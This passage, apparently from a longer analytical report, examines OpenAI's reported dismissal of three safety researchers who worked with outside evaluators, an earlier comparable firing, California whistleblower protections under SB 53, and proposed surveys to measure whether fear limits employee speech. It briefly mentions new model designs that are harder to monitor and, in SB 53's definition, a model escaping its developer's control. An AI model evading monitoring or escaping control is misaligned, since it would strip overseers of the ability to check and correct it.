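Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that OpenAI did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him they no longer trusted him, and a guard then took his badge and walked him out. If his account is right, the company gave him a narrower reason in private than it gave in public. The public reason may have been a pretext, as Balesni believes, or the company may have had further evidence and seen no point in going through it with someone it had already decided to dismiss.

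On October 8, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they denied that they were the source of a leak to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They said the article had hurt their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They also wrote that internal policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time", and that Balesni had discussed his work with board members and top executives.

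Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni communicated extensively with outside organizations, that Balesni shared materials with them, or that Wang opened an email that was not meant for her. They disagree about whether this broke the rules and whether it was the real reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the policies were still developing. Both claims could be true, because a company can have a clear general rule about secrets but no settled procedure for a new kind of investigation.

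The researchers' version is more detailed, and making up those details would be risky. OpenAI should have records of Wang's requests to the IT department, and the executives whom Balesni mentions know what they told him. OpenAI has given almost no detail, but if the information really was sensitive, it could hardly publish it to prove its case. An outside review could settle much of the dispute.

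Support for slowing AI can't explain the dismissals by itself. By October, 394 OpenAI employees had signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to Korbak and colleagues. Wang had coined the word "pacing" in this sense, and all three dismissed employees had posted on X about pacing or safety in September, according to Bot Mutiny, which cites CNBC. But Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist, had also signed the letter and had written in favor of slowing down that same month.

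A mixed explanation is harder to rule out. The three may have broken a rule that OpenAI would have overlooked in quieter employees. Only the company can check this, by looking at how it treated others who sent similar material to outsiders or opened the wrong email.

In a similar, earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of Leike's team, in April 2024, reportedly for leaking. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the leak was a safety and security document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment, after removing anything sensitive. He had also refused to sign the staff letter demanding Altman's return, and had given the board a memo criticizing the company's security. Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *OpenAI #8*, warned that this was only Aschenbrenner's side of the story. OpenAI later told The New York Times that the concerns Aschenbrenner raised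 had not led to his departure.

In both cases, OpenAI dismissed safety researchers who had shared documents with outsiders and said the dismissals had nothing to do with their opinions. Two cases in two and a half years are too few to show that OpenAI has a policy of retaliation, but staff can still learn from them that sending documents to outside researchers can get them dismissed, whatever their motives.

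### How staff read a dismissal

The fired researchers wrote that messages about their dismissal had made former colleagues "afraid to speak" and afraid to work in ways that had been normal a week earlier. They are well placed to hear from friends at OpenAI, but those friends may not be typical, and the researchers had an interest in showing that the company had done damage. No survey of OpenAI's staff confirms or contradicts their claim.

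Three dismissals could affect thousands of people by making them think that speaking publicly is riskier. Suppose an engineer has $5 million in shares that will vest over the next few years, and thinks a public complaint would add one percentage point to the chance of losing the job. The complaint has an expected cost of $50,000. If the dismissals make the engineer raise that estimate to four points, the expected cost rises to $200,000, even though no rule has changed. OpenAI's 2024 promise doesn't reduce this cost, because it protects equity that has already vested, and someone who loses the job usually loses their unvested shares.

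How far the engineer's estimate rises depends on what the dismissals seem to mean, and to work that out, staff have to interpret what their leaders say. On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators ongoing access to OpenAI similar to what employees have. Less than three weeks later, the company fired its technical contact for one of them. An employee who trusted Altman might conclude that OpenAI welcomed evaluators but wanted to control what they received, and so ask for written permission before talking to METR. One who didn't trust him might conclude that the promise was for the public, and so avoid METR altogether.

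OpenAI's leaders tried to influence this interpretation. The day before the researchers published their letter, an unnamed research leader wrote in a memo to staff that the company strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations and that "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns", according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Wang drew the opposite conclusion, writing that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

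The memo frames the problem as a few people mishandling information, and the remedy as following the rules. Wang frames it as a company punishing inconvenient people, and suggests that employees take a stand. Staff who weren't in the meetings have little evidence to decide between the two accounts, so their choice probably depends on whom they already trusted. Leaders' earlier words therefore have some influence on how much a dismissal frightens staff. The same dismissal would frighten people more at a company whose chief executive had always seemed to dislike criticism.

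Framing may also affect which complaints get employees into trouble. Aschenbrenner said that someone in OpenAI's human resources department called his worry about Chinese spies racist and unconstructive. The same worry would have been ordinary at Anthropic, whose chief executive often warns about China. But Aschenbrenner's memo also accused OpenAI of poor security, and Anthropic's managers might also have disliked such an accusation against their own company.

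The three researchers seem to have understood the value of using the company's own language. They wrote in their letter that OpenAI's mission had been central to their lives, and they repeated the line that OpenAI "is nothing without its people", which employees had posted in November 2023 to demand Altman's return.

### What whistleblower law protects

The dismissed employees probably weren't whistleblowers in the legal sense, although Congressman Greg Casar said after the dismissals that OpenAI seemed to be firing whistleblowers. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of LawAI, who explained that California generally protects people who report to the government, to law enforcement or within their own company. He knew of no law that protects people who give information to a private safety organization, and thought there probably shouldn't be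 one.

Bullock's opinion is defensible, because a private organization has no public duty to keep secrets, and an employee could choose one already hostile to the company. But METR's staff may understand a dangerous test result much better than a government lawyer would. Nolan notes that the companies were beginning to invite in evaluators like METR, although OpenAI had given METR and another group only six days for the Hugging Face investigation. A researcher whose job includes talking to evaluators can therefore have no legal protection if the employer later decides the researcher said too much.

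California's SB 53, the state's law on the most advanced AI models, added some protection in January 2026. It bars developers of these models from punishing certain employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 itself. Employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager above them or a colleague with the power to investigate. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as a model helping with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

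Large developers must also offer an anonymous way to report such dangers, and must give anyone who uses it an update at least once a month. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. This rule suits cases where the company may have had mixed motives, which are hard to rule out at OpenAI.

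SB 53 protects only those employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. A safety tester who tells the attorney general that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent should be protected. An engineer who helps train the model and reports the same thing may have to rely on older California law, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of the law.

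Most of the disagreements that AI company staff have described would fall outside both. Leike thought that safety research deserved more computing power, Cunningham that economic research was turning into advocacy, and Vendrov that Anthropic's approach to alignment would fail. None of these concerns a crime or a specific danger of 50 deaths. An employee who says the company should stop building frontier models is in the same position. American employers can usually dismiss people without giving a reason, so someone who breaks no rule can still lose their job.

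### Telling fear from framing

One way to test whether leaders' framing affects what employees say is to look for silence on subjects that no rule covers. None of the 70 employees who commented on the July letter proposed that their own company slow down alone. Such a comment wouldn't have revealed a secret or broken any obvious rule, so confidentiality can't explain its absence. But an employee might still fear that it would annoy a manager who decides on promotions.

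A company could separate the two influences by dividing its staff randomly into thirds and giving each group a different survey. The first would ask people to sign their names and say what the company should do differently. The second would ask the same question anonymously. The third would ask anonymously whether the company should slow down even if its rivals don't. Suppose 2% of the first group and 10% of the second propose slowing down alone, and 35% of the third say yes. The eight-point difference between the first two groups would measure fear, or at least a wish to please. The further 25 points would come from people who agree with the idea but don't raise it even when anonymous, as the agenda version of the claim predicts. That estimate would be somewhat too high, because some people say yes to any reasonable-sounding proposal.

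Employees' public statements are also informative. Hubinger posted his warning about extinction only weeks before Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and a company would not want such a statement in its prospectus. He had good reason to think Anthropic would tolerate the warning, since Amodei had been saying for years that AI might cause a catastrophe.

Zarkesh's letter is harder to explain by fear of penalties. He says he didn't recognize his own bias until he had left, and penalties that can keep people from saying what they think don't usually keep them from noticing it.

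The evidence that fear limits speech is stronger at OpenAI. Under its exit agreements, former employees could lose a great deal of money for criticizing the company. The four current employees who signed the 2024 letter did so anonymously, and the company has twice dismissed safety researchers after they shared material with outsiders. Still, OpenAI employees kept talking to reporters after the October dismissals, since Mills found some in November who feared that unreleased models were unsafe. Fear may have led some employees to criticize the company in anonymous conversations instead of signed posts, which would make OpenAI's staff seem less worried than they are.

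Researchers could also use the October dismissals to measure this, by counting how often OpenAI employees posted about safety under their own names in the three months before and after, and comparing the change with that at Anthropic, where nothing similar had happened. If OpenAI's staff posted less only about outside evaluators, they had probably learned a rule about sharing information. But if they also posted less about extinction and the pace of development, which Altman was still discussing in public, they had become afraid to speak about safety more generally.
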